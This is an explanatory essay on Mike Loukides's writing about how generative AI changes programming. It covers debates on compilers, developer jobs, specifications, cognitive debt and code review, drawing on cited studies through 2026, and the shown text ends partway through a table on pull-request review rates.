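# Mike Loukides on how generative AI changes programming and software developers

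## Who is Mike Loukides, and what did he first ask about code written by AI?

Mike Loukides is a writer and editor at O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical books and sells online training to programmers. Since 2021 he has written a series of essays on how programming changes when AI systems write the code. He thinks programming will change a great deal but won't end, because writing code has always been easier than working out what problem the software should solve and keeping the result simple enough for people to manage.

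Mike Loukides is an editor who has programmed, not a researcher. VentureBeat's author page, *Mike Loukides, O'Reilly Media*, gives his title as Vice President of Emerging Tech Content and lists his books, including *System Performance Tuning* and the co-authored *Unix Power Tools*. The Org's *Mike Loukides*, a weaker source because it is a business directory profile, states that he joined O'Reilly in 1990 and has degrees in electrical engineering and English. He started programming on a PDP-8 minicomputer in assembly language, a thin layer over the machine's own instructions. Much of his writing about AI makes comparisons with that era.

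The essays appear on O'Reilly Radar, the company's trend-watching publication. Loukides and his colleague Roger Magoulas explained in *What is O'Reilly Radar?* (2019) that its staff draw on their reading, their industry contacts, surveys, and data on what customers study on O'Reilly's learning platform. Loukides's pieces on programming are short commentary, not studies. He raises more questions than he settles, and the only experiments he includes are ones he could run on a laptop.

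O'Reilly also has a financial interest in the answer, since it makes its money from developers who keep learning. On the sign-up page for its 2025 event *Coding with AI*, the company assured readers that AI was not replacing developers and was giving them new skills to master. Its founder, Tim O'Reilly, made the same case in *AI and Programming*, the published version of his opening remarks to an event with more than 20,000 sign-ups. This doesn't make Loukides wrong, but it does mean that his optimism needs support from people with nothing to sell to programmers.

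In April 2026 O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch*, the monthly column that Loukides compiles, announced that its staff now worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. O'Reilly's list of his articles credits two pieces from May 2026 to "Mike Loukides, Claude". His essays on programming from the same spring are credited only to him.

### From completing lines to running tests

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, including source code, to predict what comes next. It generates text by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment to the text so far. If that text is a programmer's comment describing a function, the likely continuation is the function's code, but nothing in this procedure checks whether the code works.

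GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, introduced its coding assistant Copilot in 2021. Copilot worked in the programmer's editor and suggested completions for lines and functions, using an OpenAI model named Codex. That August, Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot AI Improved, Offered as API* (2021) described a demonstration in which OpenAI staff used plain English to produce a small game about a man dodging a boulder. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, let people ask for a whole program in conversation. By January 2024 it could also run the Python it wrote, collect the error messages and try again.

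Coding agents extend that loop by carrying out a task over many steps, editing files and running tests themselves. Simon Willison, a developer who blogs about these tools, told a journalist that programmers "have it easy" compared with lawyers. The article, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that this is because nobody can automatically check a legal brief for made-up material.

### What he expected before Copilot

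Loukides had been writing about automated programming for years by then. In *What machine learning means for software development* (2018), he and Ben Lorica expected machines to take over much of what people called programming, and pointed out that this had happened before. Compilers, programs that translate source code into machine instructions by fixed rules, had long ago freed programmers from writing those instructions by hand.

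If AI was going to write the code, people would need some way to describe the code they wanted. In *Toward the next generation of programming tools*, Loukides (2019) expected them to use a visual language, drawing instead of typing. He conceded in *Fearing the Wrong Thing* (2023) that he had been wrong, since the next step turned out to be describing code in ordinary prose. He also misjudged the pace. In July 2020, after Microsoft showed an experimental system that wrote short functions from comments, he wrote in *Automated Coding and the Future of Programming* (2020) that the ability to build a large program from a written specification was ["probably dozens of years out"]. *No Work for Coders* describes how, within a few years, the tools went from finishing single lines to generating complex programs.

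Two months later, Loukides (2020) did better in *Pair Programming with AI*. He imagined an editor in which the programmer writes a rough description in English, the AI answers with a sketch, and the programmer fills in the code with help from a model trained on GitHub. Copilot arrived less than a year later. The idea for the editor grew out of a conversation with Kevlin Henney, a software consultant and author who later worked with him on his first essay about Copilot.

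### "We will, until we don't"

In *The Quality of Auto-Generated Code*, Loukides and Henney (2021) asked whether anyone would care if Copilot's code was good. By "good" they meant readable, well organized, and easy to change years later, as distinct from correct. Their example was a function that sorts a list.

A unit test is a small automatic check on one piece of a program. For a sorting function, it might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and pass the function if it returns 1, 2, 3. Quicksort, a standard method, picks one number, puts the smaller numbers on one side and the larger on the other, then repeats this on each side until there is nothing left to split. Permutation sort tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one. Both pass the test, and nobody would notice the difference because three numbers have only six orderings. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 quintillion, and a computer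 checking a billion of them every second could take 77 years. Quicksort typically needs fewer than a hundred comparisons. To sort N numbers, quicksort's work grows roughly as N log N and permutation sort's as N!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N.

A stricter test, which gave the slow function twenty numbers and one second to finish, would catch the problem. Loukides and Henney assumed that somebody would solve the speed problem, and asked instead whether each variable has a sensible name, whether the modules fit together, and whether a stranger could maintain the code. Passing a test is no evidence either way on these questions.

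They guessed that the measurable aspects of code would improve and the others would get worse. They compared this to breeding dogs for one trait and ending up with hips that don't work. Tools can already correct indentation, but even an algorithm that scored readability and limited the training data to the top tenth of code might not detect a misleading name or a badly structured project. People can judge such things, but they are slow, and relying on their judgment makes training less automatic.

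The breeding comparison only works if the measured and unmeasured qualities diverge, and they may not always. Code with a clear structure is often easier to get right, so pressure for correct code could also produce some good structure. Loukides and Henney's guess allows for that possibility.

They also worried that Copilot, which had learned from code that people wrote, would learn from its own output if programmers filled GitHub with it. They thought one could argue that this would make later versions' code either better or worse, since programmers themselves improve code by writing, running and correcting it in a loop.

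Loukides (2023), in *Model Collapse*, returned to this with more alarm. He cited GitHub's figure that Copilot was writing 46% of code, though the figure covered only developers who used Copilot, not everything on the site. He then tried a statistical analogy. He generated 1,000 random numbers with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, used the list's mean and standard deviation to generate a new list, and kept repeating the process. The standard deviation, which he had expected to stay near 1, fell to about 0.45 on average after 1,000 rounds and to 0.0004 after 10,000.

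The spread narrows because each round multiplies it by a random factor close to 1, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves 99% of the original spread. These losses add up over thousands of rounds. Scientific American reported that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues saw the same narrowing in a small language model, OPT-125m.

Loukides's experiment uses each list to make the next without filtering any of them. But a company training a model on code can throw out whatever fails to compile or fails its tests, which protects only the qualities that tests can measure. So for code, the feedback problem mostly comes back to the first problem, because the qualities at risk are still the ones that no test measures.

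Loukides and Henney asked whether we care how generated code is written, and answered, "We will, until we don't." A programmer who compiles a C program almost never looks at the resulting machine instructions or cares whether they are elegant, and Loukides and Henney thought generated code could go the same way. People need it to be readable as long as they have to debug it. Loukides and Henney expected them to stop caring once they can trust it, and thought the change would come quickly.

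### Why Copilot was not a compiler

Ten months later, in *On Technique*, Loukides (2022) asked what it would take to get there. The essay starts with image generators such as DALL-E, which let people with an idea for a picture skip learning to paint. Copilot had not done the same for software. Its users no longer had to remember syntax or library function names, but they still needed to have a design in mind and know whether the result was right. Their prompts were "really a sort of pseudo-code", the half-English outline that programmers write before the actual code.

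Loukides expected colleagues to insist that everyone would always need C, Java, or Python, and he wasn't convinced. In the 1950s, programmers resisted the first programming languages, including Fortran and COBOL, because they thought programmers had to understand the machine, but hardly anyone works at the machine level now.

Still, Copilot lacked the reliability that had let programmers forget the machine. They had to check whether its code was correct, which they rarely do with a compiler's output. It might produce different code from the same prompt the next time, and any update to the model would probably change the results again. Loukides thought maintenance made this worse. Most professional programming is work on old code, and good practice is to change as little as possible when fixing a bug. If a team kept only its prompts and regenerated the program from them for every fix, each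 repair would produce a new program that had to be tested from scratch.

Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, explained that removing the randomness from a language model's answers would not solve the problem. A user can turn a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, down to zero, but that helps only while the prompt and the model both stay the same. Programmers change the prompt because the program needs to change, and the company that runs the model updates it on its own schedule.

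Compilers also vary in their output. In *Formal Informal Languages* (2022), Loukides noted that two C compilers, GCC and Clang, turn the same program into different machine code, and nobody minds because the program does the same thing. A published standard defines what each line of C means. Henney used the term "repository of determinism" for the layer where a programmer can find out exactly what the computer will do. That layer used to be assembly language, since early compilers had bugs and every vendor's version had its quirks. It moved up to the source code as standards took hold and compilers became reliable. A compiler bug departs from the standard, so somebody can identify it and fix it. An English prompt has no standard behind it, and two reasonable readers may disagree about what it means. This makes the history of compilers a less encouraging precedent for anyone who expects language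 models to earn the same trust in time.

Others have drawn the comparison differently. In *Large Language Models*, Marcondes, Almeida and Novais (2023) treated the models as compilers for a new layer of language above today's, because they translate a description into a program much as a compiler translates a program into machine code. That describes the translation fairly, but it doesn't supply the guarantee. Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues studied early reports from programmers using these tools and found that the work shared some properties with compilation but also differed from it fundamentally. *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025) describes asking two leading models of the time, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Deep Think, to compile a trivial C program. Both declined and offered a script that would run GCC or Clang. The test is a year old and is weak evidence of what current models could do if pushed.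 Still, the division of labor makes sense, because a model that can call a reliable compiler doesn't need to imitate one.

### What would have to be true

Put together, the essays of 2021 and 2022 imply four conditions for no longer reading generated code:

- People can state what the program should do precisely enough, and have tests to match.
- The code is correct, and fast enough, so reliably that nobody has to debug it by reading it.
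- The program's behavior stays the same when someone regenerates it or updates the model.
- Fixing a bug or adding a feature changes only what it needs to, without a person going through the old code by hand.

The first may be the hardest. Loukides and Henney suspected that the description would have to be almost as detailed as code in a modern programming language, so writing it would itself be programming, which would defeat the purpose. Loukides saw a possible solution in HTML, the language of web pages, which let people describe things that had once required a program.

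Agents have eased the third condition indirectly. They usually edit existing files instead of starting again from a prompt, so the source code remains the fixed record. Loukides recommended this in 2024, when he advised treating the AI's output as a first draft and not regenerating it after that. But a record is only useful if someone can consult it, so the code still needs to be readable. People who use agents daily are still working out how much of it a person must read. Willison wrote in September 2026 that the key skill is to confidently instruct agents and confidently verify their changes, which sometimes, but not always, means reviewing every line. Loukides addressed the same problem that year in his essay "Beyond Code Review".

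In 2022, Loukides asked whether people "in the 2030s or 2040s" would just tell some future Copilot what they wanted a program to be. He thought a world in which only a few specialists needed to know C, Java or Python was still a long way off. Within a year, he was responding to Matt Welsh, an AI startup founder who was already talking about the end of programming itself (Loukides, 2023, *Fearing the Wrong Thing*).

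## Will AI put an end to programming?

Welsh thought AI would put an end to programming. He had taught computer science at Harvard and managed engineers at Google before founding Fixie, a startup that sold tools for building software on language models. Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* recounts that in early 2023 he published an opinion piece comparing programmers to dinosaurs waiting for a meteor.

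Welsh predicted that AI would write whatever programs people still needed. His bolder prediction was that most software would no longer consist of programs, because a trained model would do the work itself. For example, to handle shoe returns today, a programmer writes code that finds the order, checks the date and issues a label. Under the bolder prediction, the shop would tell a language model in English how it handles returns, and the model would read the customer's message and take each step. Welsh repeated this on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, adding that people in fields like medicine no longer needed a computer scientist to translate their ideas. Loukides already knew a version of the argument. In *The Road to Software 2.0* (2019), he and Lorica had discussed AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's idea that training would replace writing instructions one by one.

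Welsh also compared the cost of engineers and AI in the slides for his talk *Large language models and the end of programming* (2023). He put the cost of a software engineer at $312,000 a year with benefits, or $1,200 per working day. He assumed that an engineer adds about 100 lines of code a day, and priced the same amount of code from GPT-3 at 12 cents. (His inputs, 1,000 fragments of text at two cents per thousand, come to two cents.) His software team of the future had a human product manager, an AI that wrote the code and a human who reviewed it. He dated computer science "1959-2030", but expected it to survive as a specialty that few people needed.

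### A fifth of the job

In "Fearing the Wrong Thing" (July 2023), Loukides admitted that some companies would use AI to replace people, and that programmers who worked for them risked losing their jobs. He advised those programmers to find an employer who didn't see them as an expense, saying the job market was great and likely to stay that way. But he expected AI to replace few programmers overall, because they spend little of their time writing code.

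Loukides estimated, from years of watching programmers, that they spend 15% to 20% of their time coding. The top few articles he found through a web search gave figures from 10% to 40%. He had seen estimates that AI saved 80% of coding time but didn't believe them, and thought 25% to 50% more likely. If coding takes 20% of the working week, halving it with AI saves the programmer 10% of the week, and eliminating it would save 20%.

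Better sources also vary widely on how much of their time developers spend coding. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a 2019 paper that found estimates from 9% to 61% in earlier studies. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon's developers spend about an hour a day coding, or about 13% of an eight-hour day. So 20% is a reasonable guess for many developers but far too low for some.

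Welsh's price comparison wrongly treats 100 lines of code as everything an engineer does in a day. If coding is roughly a fifth of the job, it accounts for about $240 of the $1,200. The other $960 or so pays for finding out what users need, designing, testing, debugging, reviewing other people's code, checking security and attending meetings, some of them unproductive.

### What if AI helps with the other 80%?

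Loukides's sum leaves something out too. Let c be the share of working time spent on coding, r the fraction by which AI cuts coding time, and q the fraction by which it cuts the time for everything else. Then:

saving = c·r + (1 − c)·q

His 2023 figures set q at zero, and the table shows how much depends on that. Its last column is the amount of work the same person could do in the same hours, calculated as 1 divided by the share of time still needed.

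| Coding share (c) | Cut in coding (r) | Cut in other work (q) | Time saved | Work in the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 1.11 times |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 20% | 100% | 25% | 40% | 1.67 times |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 2.5 times |

If coding takes a fifth of a programmer's time, cutting the rest of the job by a quarter saves as much time as eliminating coding. In 2023 Loukides had decent reasons to expect only a small saving on the rest. ChatGPT was poor at design, and someone had to find the mistakes in its code. He also expected AI to add work to security checks, because programmers struggle to see the security implications of code they didn't write.

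Two years later, in *The Other 80%*, Loukides (2025) repeated the point that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took, this time calling it by its usual name, Amdahl's law. He argued that the real opportunity lay in the rest of the work, such as documentation, handling proposed changes, and the automated pipeline that builds and tests software. He took this from a talk by Angie Jones, whose team had built AI tools for these stages. He also thought the next bottleneck would be the rest of the company, since a finished product is of little use if the sales staff don't understand it yet. The essay is about productivity and doesn't revisit his forecast about jobs, though it should have, because that forecast depended on AI not affecting most of the work.

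Time savings alone don't determine the number of jobs, which also depends on how much software people want. If developers save 20% of their time and demand stays the same, employers need 20% fewer of them. If demand grows by 25%, employers need as many as before. At a 60% saving, demand has to grow to two and a half times its old level to keep everybody employed. Loukides addressed demand only in an aside, but his case depends more on it than on the arithmetic. He said he had yet to meet a programmer who was underworked or who wasn't up against an impossible deadline.

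### Is a prompt a program?

Loukides also argues that writing a detailed prompt is a form of programming, so programming would continue even if nobody wrote code again. He and Henney had touched on this argument in 2021. Loukides had shown Tim O'Reilly experiments with detailed prompts that Ethan and Lilach Mollick had written for use in classrooms, and O'Reilly responded, "This prompt is really programming." Loukides agreed, because the person writing such a prompt still tells a computer what to do, step by step, only without a formal syntax. On this view, the change Welsh called the end of programming is a new way of programming.

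Welsh and Loukides disagree partly about what to call programming. Both expected people to instruct computers in ordinary language, and the name for that matters little to a developer worried about next year's salary. Their more important disagreement is about who can do it. If a doctor can get working software by describing it, the profession could shrink while more people than ever "program". But the doctor will still need help if getting the description right takes training.

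Narayanan and Kapoor think the second outcome is more likely. They point out that Fortran, COBOL and the database language SQL all raised hopes that ordinary people would soon write their own software, but the hard part turned out to be judgment and accountability, not syntax. Loukides's version fits a prompt that spells out each step. But someone who gives a coding agent a two-sentence goal has left most of the decisions to the agent, and it's a stretch to call those two sentences the program. It's easier to defend the narrower claim that the person still has to decide what they want and judge whether they got it.

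### The earlier ends of programming

Tim O'Reilly made the argument about demand that Loukides had only touched on. In a February 2025 essay, O'Reilly listed earlier times when programming as people knew it had ended. Programmers once connected circuits by hand, then flipped switches to enter binary code, then wrote assembly language, then used compilers. BASIC let children and garage entrepreneurs write programs. With Windows, programmers no longer had to write their own code for every printer and modem, and WordPress let people build websites without programming. Each time, old skills lost value, but software got cheaper, people wanted more of it, and the number of programmers grew.

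He then applied this to AI with a deliberately bold assumption. If AI makes programmers ten times as productive, and there are 20 times as many opportunities to use software, the world needs twice as many programmers. The arithmetic is right, but he assumed the figure of 20, and a figure of five would mean the world needs half as many programmers.

The history shows that large gains in productivity can go along with more jobs, and anyone who infers mass unemployment from productivity alone has to explain why it didn't happen before. But the history can't show that demand will keep growing faster than productivity. O'Reilly conceded that employment falls once demand is satisfied, but thought software was far from that point. He drew on the economist James Bessen, who studied the textile mills of the Industrial Revolution. Bessen (2026) writes in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*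 that textile employment grew for over a century as cloth got cheaper, until by the middle of the 20th century people's closets were full and lower prices no longer increased sales much.

Compilers also never decided how a program should work, so every extra program still needed a programmer. If agents can do most of that job, extra demand for software may mean more work for agents rather than programmers. Bessen allows for this too, but thinks people will still be needed in the near future to design and verify products.

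The mills are also a discouraging precedent for pay. According to O'Reilly's account of Bessen's work, wages stayed flat or depressed for most of the first 50 years of the Industrial Revolution, partly because factory owners kept the gains.

### What the tools can do in 2026

Loukides doubted in 2023 that AI saved 80% of coding time. That doubt is harder to defend now. According to a securities filing by Anthropic, which Infobae covered in October 2026, Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work. For them, r (the cut in coding time) must be close to its maximum.

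That alone wouldn't undermine his argument, which allows for coding time to reach zero. Evidence that AI can do the other work is a more serious challenge. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026. A 27-hour task involves more than typing code, so tasks of that length include a good deal of the debugging and testing that Loukides had placed outside AI's reach. However, these tasks have checkable answers, so somebody has already decided what counts as success.

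OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents working inside the company completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. So the division between what AI does well and badly is no longer between coding and "the rest of the job", as it was in Loukides's calculation. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, twice Welsh's estimate of what a human engineer costs per day.

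The best evidence for Loukides's side is that developers who adopt AI tools increase their output of code far more than their releases of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same period might have included undetected AI users. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from code completion to autonomous agents, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits, the bundles of changes that developers save to a project, rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their software releases by 30%.

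Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop-off to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. Roughly, if AI's contribution became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%, because the work requires both. This is close to what Loukides predicted, and the 30% is near the 25% in the second row of the table. The match is partly luck, since releases don't measure everything a developer does, and the study leaves out companies' internal software.

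The same data count against Welsh's bolder prediction, at least so far. If models were replacing programs, there should be less code, but there is vastly more. Loukides also wrote that the revolution would lead to "better software", and there is little sign of that yet. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large marketplaces since mid-2025, although the increase was slight in one. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them.

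### More developers, but slower growth

Bessen, who does not sell training courses, counted a record 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. From 2022 through 2025, output per developer grew 6.0% a year, up from 3.9% before, while total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year. In *The data does not show mass unemployment*, Lemire (2026) found that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021 and their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* reported a 15% rise in US software job listings, led by senior and AI-related roles.

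US labor statistics separate "computer programmers", who mostly turn other people's designs into code, from software developers, who do more of the whole job. Programmers have done worse, and their number has been falling for decades, since long before ChatGPT. That fits Loukides's arithmetic well, because a better tool can take away more of a job when coding makes up a larger share of it.

He was also right that some employers would cut staff, though often before AI could do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and 2% because of AI they had put to use. New York State asks companies to tick a box on their mass layoff notices if AI played a part. By late May 2026 only one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, though companies may have reasons to leave it blank.

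Most of AI's effect on developer jobs is likely to appear in hiring rather than layoffs, because a company that needs fewer developers can simply hire fewer. Economists at the Federal Reserve, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor summarize, estimate that developer employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT than it would have without AI. The true figure may be smaller, because their method misses the self-employed. On a base of 2.5 million developers, their estimate comes to about 75,000 fewer jobs added a year. This is compatible with Loukides's forecast that AI would replace few programmers, since nobody lost those jobs, but it is harder to reconcile with his forecast that the job market would stay great.

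## What must people still understand when AI writes the code?

Loukides's forecast about jobs assumed that developers would have plenty left to do once AI wrote the code. In four essays between 2023 and 2026, he described that work as understanding what problem the software solves and how its parts fit together. In that time, he changed his mind about whether people also have to read the code.

### Complexity is hard to measure

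In *The Real Problem with Software Development* (2023), Loukides argues that the problem is controlling complexity, not writing code, an idea he took from a tweet whose author he couldn't remember. A program starts out simple, but each version adds a few features, and after some years nobody can understand it.

Somebody still has to fix the code that AI writes. Loukides quoted Brian Kernighan, co-author of the standard book on the C language, as saying that debugging is twice as hard as writing a program. It follows that people who write the cleverest code they can aren't clever enough to debug it, so good programmers write code that is a little longer and plainer than it could be. With generated code, the person debugging may not have been able to write it at all. Loukides concluded that people would have to understand the code until AI could either write it as reliably as a compiler or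 debug it for them.

Telling the AI to keep things simple would help, but people would need to say what "simple" means. Lines of code are easy to count, and many developers once tried to minimize them. But packing several steps into one line lowers the count while making the code harder to read. Loukides himself made a program more complicated by removing one of two very similar functions.

Loukides also thought it was too early even to ask whether AI could manage the complexity of large systems, which can run to millions of lines of code, when they didn't fit within the amount of text a model could consider at once. When he wrote the essay, the highest limit was 100,000 tokens, or about 80,000 words, in Anthropic's Claude 2. By 2024, Google offered a model that could take in a million tokens. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is about 100,000 lines, so the largest systems still don't fit.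 But coding agents don't need to take in a whole system at once, because they can search the files and open the ones that matter for the task.

The early evidence on this question is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company whose code had grown to about 6.5 million lines. By April 2026 the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests, or proposed code changes, as written by AI. After adopting AI, developers produced 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, AI helped less with older code, the kind that worried Loukides.

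### What the team knows and the model doesn't

By early 2025 the models had improved, and Loukides was writing about context instead of prompts. His spring essay on developers and AI distinguishes explicit from implicit context. Explicit context is whatever the model can access, such as code, documents and the conversation so far. Implicit context is what the people on a project know but never write down. For instance, everyone at a shoe shop may know that staff bend the return rules for regular customers, but an AI that has seen only the written policy will build software that turns those customers away.

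Loukides expected a good prompt to be longer than the code it produced. That expectation hasn't held up well, because agents can now do a lot with a short request by reading the project's files. However, they still don't have access to information that nobody has written down.

He also held people responsible for structuring the code, which means deciding how to divide it into modules and arrange the data. He wrote that if people neglect this, generated code accumulates technical debt, the extra work that working but badly structured code causes later. Loukides doubted that AI could understand badly structured code much better than people can, so he questioned the argument that structure wouldn't matter if only AI ever had to read the code. He also pointed out that important software often stays in use for decades. He thought developers could ask AI for advice on structure, but that following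 it without thinking was no better than accepting code without testing it.

### From reviewing code to verifying behavior

A year later, in *Beyond Code Review* (2026), Loukides gave up on having people inspect every line of generated code, calling it untenable because AI produces far more than they can review. Other people's code is harder to understand than one's own, and he thought machine-generated code was harder still, so reviewing soon uses up the time that AI saves in writing. He also doubted that code review, in which another developer reads a change before the team accepts it, had ever been worth the effort.

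He proposed to rely on specification-driven development, in which people concentrate on describing what a system must do and on checking that it does it. For a shop that wants software to handle returns, the process might go like this:

1. The team writes a specification. It covers behavior, such as refunding unworn shoes within 30 days, and qualities, such as keeping records that an auditor can follow.
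2. Developers and AI plan how to build the system, with people responsible for the architecture.
3. An agent writes the code.
4. Automated tests check the rules, and people try the software and judge whether it solves the shop's problem.
5. A tester exchanges a pair of shoes and finds that the software won't take back the replacement. Nobody had thought about exchanges, so the team adds a rule and a test, and the agent changes the code.

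The fifth step separates this process from the old "waterfall" method, in which a team wrote a detailed specification, built what it described and shipped the result. Loukides expected the specification to change whenever users explained themselves better or developers understood the goals more deeply. He pointed to Plumb, a tool by Drew Breunig that keeps the specification, tests, code changes and conversations with the AI together, so developers can look up why the software is the way it is. He admitted Plumb lacked important features.

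As in his earlier essays, Loukides compared AI code generation to compilers, whose output almost nobody reads. In his proposal, the specification and its tests have to serve the purpose that a published standard serves for a compiler. How well they do so depends on how much the team thought to write down.

### Losing track of the design

Two months later, in *Burnout and Cognitive Debt* (2026), Loukides wrote about what happens to the people who run the agents. He drew on Steve Yegge, a programmer who found working with agents exhausting and recommended no more than four or five hours of it a day. He combined this with the idea of cognitive debt, as described by Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria.

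Unlike technical debt, which is in the code, cognitive debt is in developers' heads. Storey (2026) built on an old argument by the computer scientist Peter Naur that a program is also its developers' shared theory of what the code does, why they wrote it that way and how they can change it. A team can lose that theory even if the code is easy to read. Storey described a team of students who, seven or eight weeks into a course, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

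Loukides connected this to fatigue. A tired developer is tempted to accept code because it works and passes its tests, without asking how it fits the overall plan. That makes the next change harder, and eventually new features and bug fixes become difficult or impossible. He had made this mistake with handwritten code, adding two features without much thought and then finding no sensible place for the third. Teams that use agents reach that point sooner. He thought agents could reduce technical debt with proper guidance, but couldn't yet keep track of a project's structure over the long term.

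The evidence for cognitive debt is still mostly anecdotal. Storey doesn't say how much of the students' code AI had written. Willison comes closer to testing Loukides's worry. He deliberately had AI add whole features to some of his projects without reviewing the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects and could no longer decide with confidence what to do next. In contrast, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers took over code that others had written with AI's help, and found it no harder to maintain. That result is reassuring about technical debt but is weaker evidence about cognitive debt, because people who inherit code have to learn its design whoever wrote it.

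### Can people know a system without reading it?

In a March 2026 essay, Loukides wanted to free people from reading generated code, but in a May essay he warned that debt could grow without limit "if nobody is looking hard at the code". The two essays don't flatly contradict each other, because people can understand how a system fits together without reading every line. The chief architect of a large program has never read all of it. A person can study which modules exist, what each one is responsible for and how data moves between them, and rely on tests to check the code inside each module.

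However, developers have usually learned a system's structure by working on its code. A specification is a poor substitute because it describes what the system does, and two programs can do the same thing with completely different structures. Storey uses a separate term, intent debt, for missing records of a system's goals and the reasons behind it. A good specification reduces intent debt, but it doesn't show developers where to change the code.

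People may also stop understanding the code without noticing. Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, explains in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that programmers working without AI soon find out if they don't understand the code, because they can't change it. Someone approving an AI's change that has already passed its tests gets no such warning. Spinellis adds that people tend to overestimate how well they could explain a mechanism, and that generated code looks plausible even when it is wrong.

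In May, Loukides quoted Storey's warning that "velocity without understanding is not sustainable". In the same article, Storey suggests that teams might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships, and recommends code reviews to rebuild shared understanding. Loukides didn't mention either suggestion, and in March he had called something close to the first untenable. So his two essays are consistent only if a team sets aside time to learn the structure in some other way, and he doesn't say how.

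Mario Zechner, who built an agent framework called Pi, advises developers to generate only as much code each day as they can review, and to write the architecture by hand. Willison agrees about the problem but isn't convinced that writing by hand is the best solution. Storey thinks that deliberate use of AI could also help by making a team's thinking more visible. One developer whom Willison quotes asks the model for two versions of every plan, a technical one for the model and a readable essay for himself.

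### What is code review for?

*Beyond Code Review* annoyed some programmers. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN.net, posted its description of code review as "an expensive way to do something that may not be all that useful", and added sarcastically that everyone would just have to get the specifications right. Lars Marowsky-Brée replied that this would be fine once AI could translate natural language into machine code reliably and reproducibly. Another reply pointed out that review makes the author and the reviewer agree on requirements. Even if the code passes every test, the reviewer can still say that it isn't what they need.

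Loukides partly answers Marowsky-Brée. Loukides's process doesn't need a reliable translation, because the team verifies the result and tries again if it finds mistakes. But verification catches only what someone has thought to test or happens to notice in use. It misses hidden structure and rare cases that nobody imagined.

Loukides agrees that people must settle the requirements, and would have them do so in the specification and when they try out the result. David Poll, who leads the code review group at GitHub, thinks much of this happens in review. In *Fragments*, the software design writer Martin Fowler (2026) quotes Poll's view that review answers the question "Should this be part of my product?" Poll spent five and a half years on a council that reviewed programming interfaces at Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. The most useful comments there were never about bugs.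 A reviewer might point out, for example, that a new interface implied a way of thinking that contradicted what the company had shipped the previous quarter. Fowler adds that review also helps people communicate and bring several perspectives to a product.

Loukides and Poll both want people to ask whether a team is building the right thing, and they disagree mainly about when. Loukides puts much of that judgment into the specification. Poll, in Aviator's *GitHub's David Poll on the Future of Code Review* (2026), expects more of it to happen around real code, because code is now so cheap that a team can build something, look at it and throw it away. Both have room for the other's approach, since Loukides's specification changes after people see the software, and Poll expects specifications to serve as guardrails. Poll doesn't insist on reading every line either. He wants tools that direct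 people's attention to the parts where their judgment matters. (GitHub sells code review tools, and Aviator sells a product meant to replace code review.)

Research from before the AI boom partly supports Loukides on bugs. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Jacek Czerwonka and Michaela Greiler drew on experience and data from Microsoft to argue that reviews often miss the functional problems that should block a change. But they wrote that nobody can ignore the social side of review, and they wanted companies to use reviews more precisely rather than abandon them. Their findings weaken the case for review as a way to find bugs, but they don't weaken Poll's case.

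### A company that read less of its code

At the company that He and colleagues studied, code review couldn't keep up with the growth in code changes. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The total volume of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

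| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
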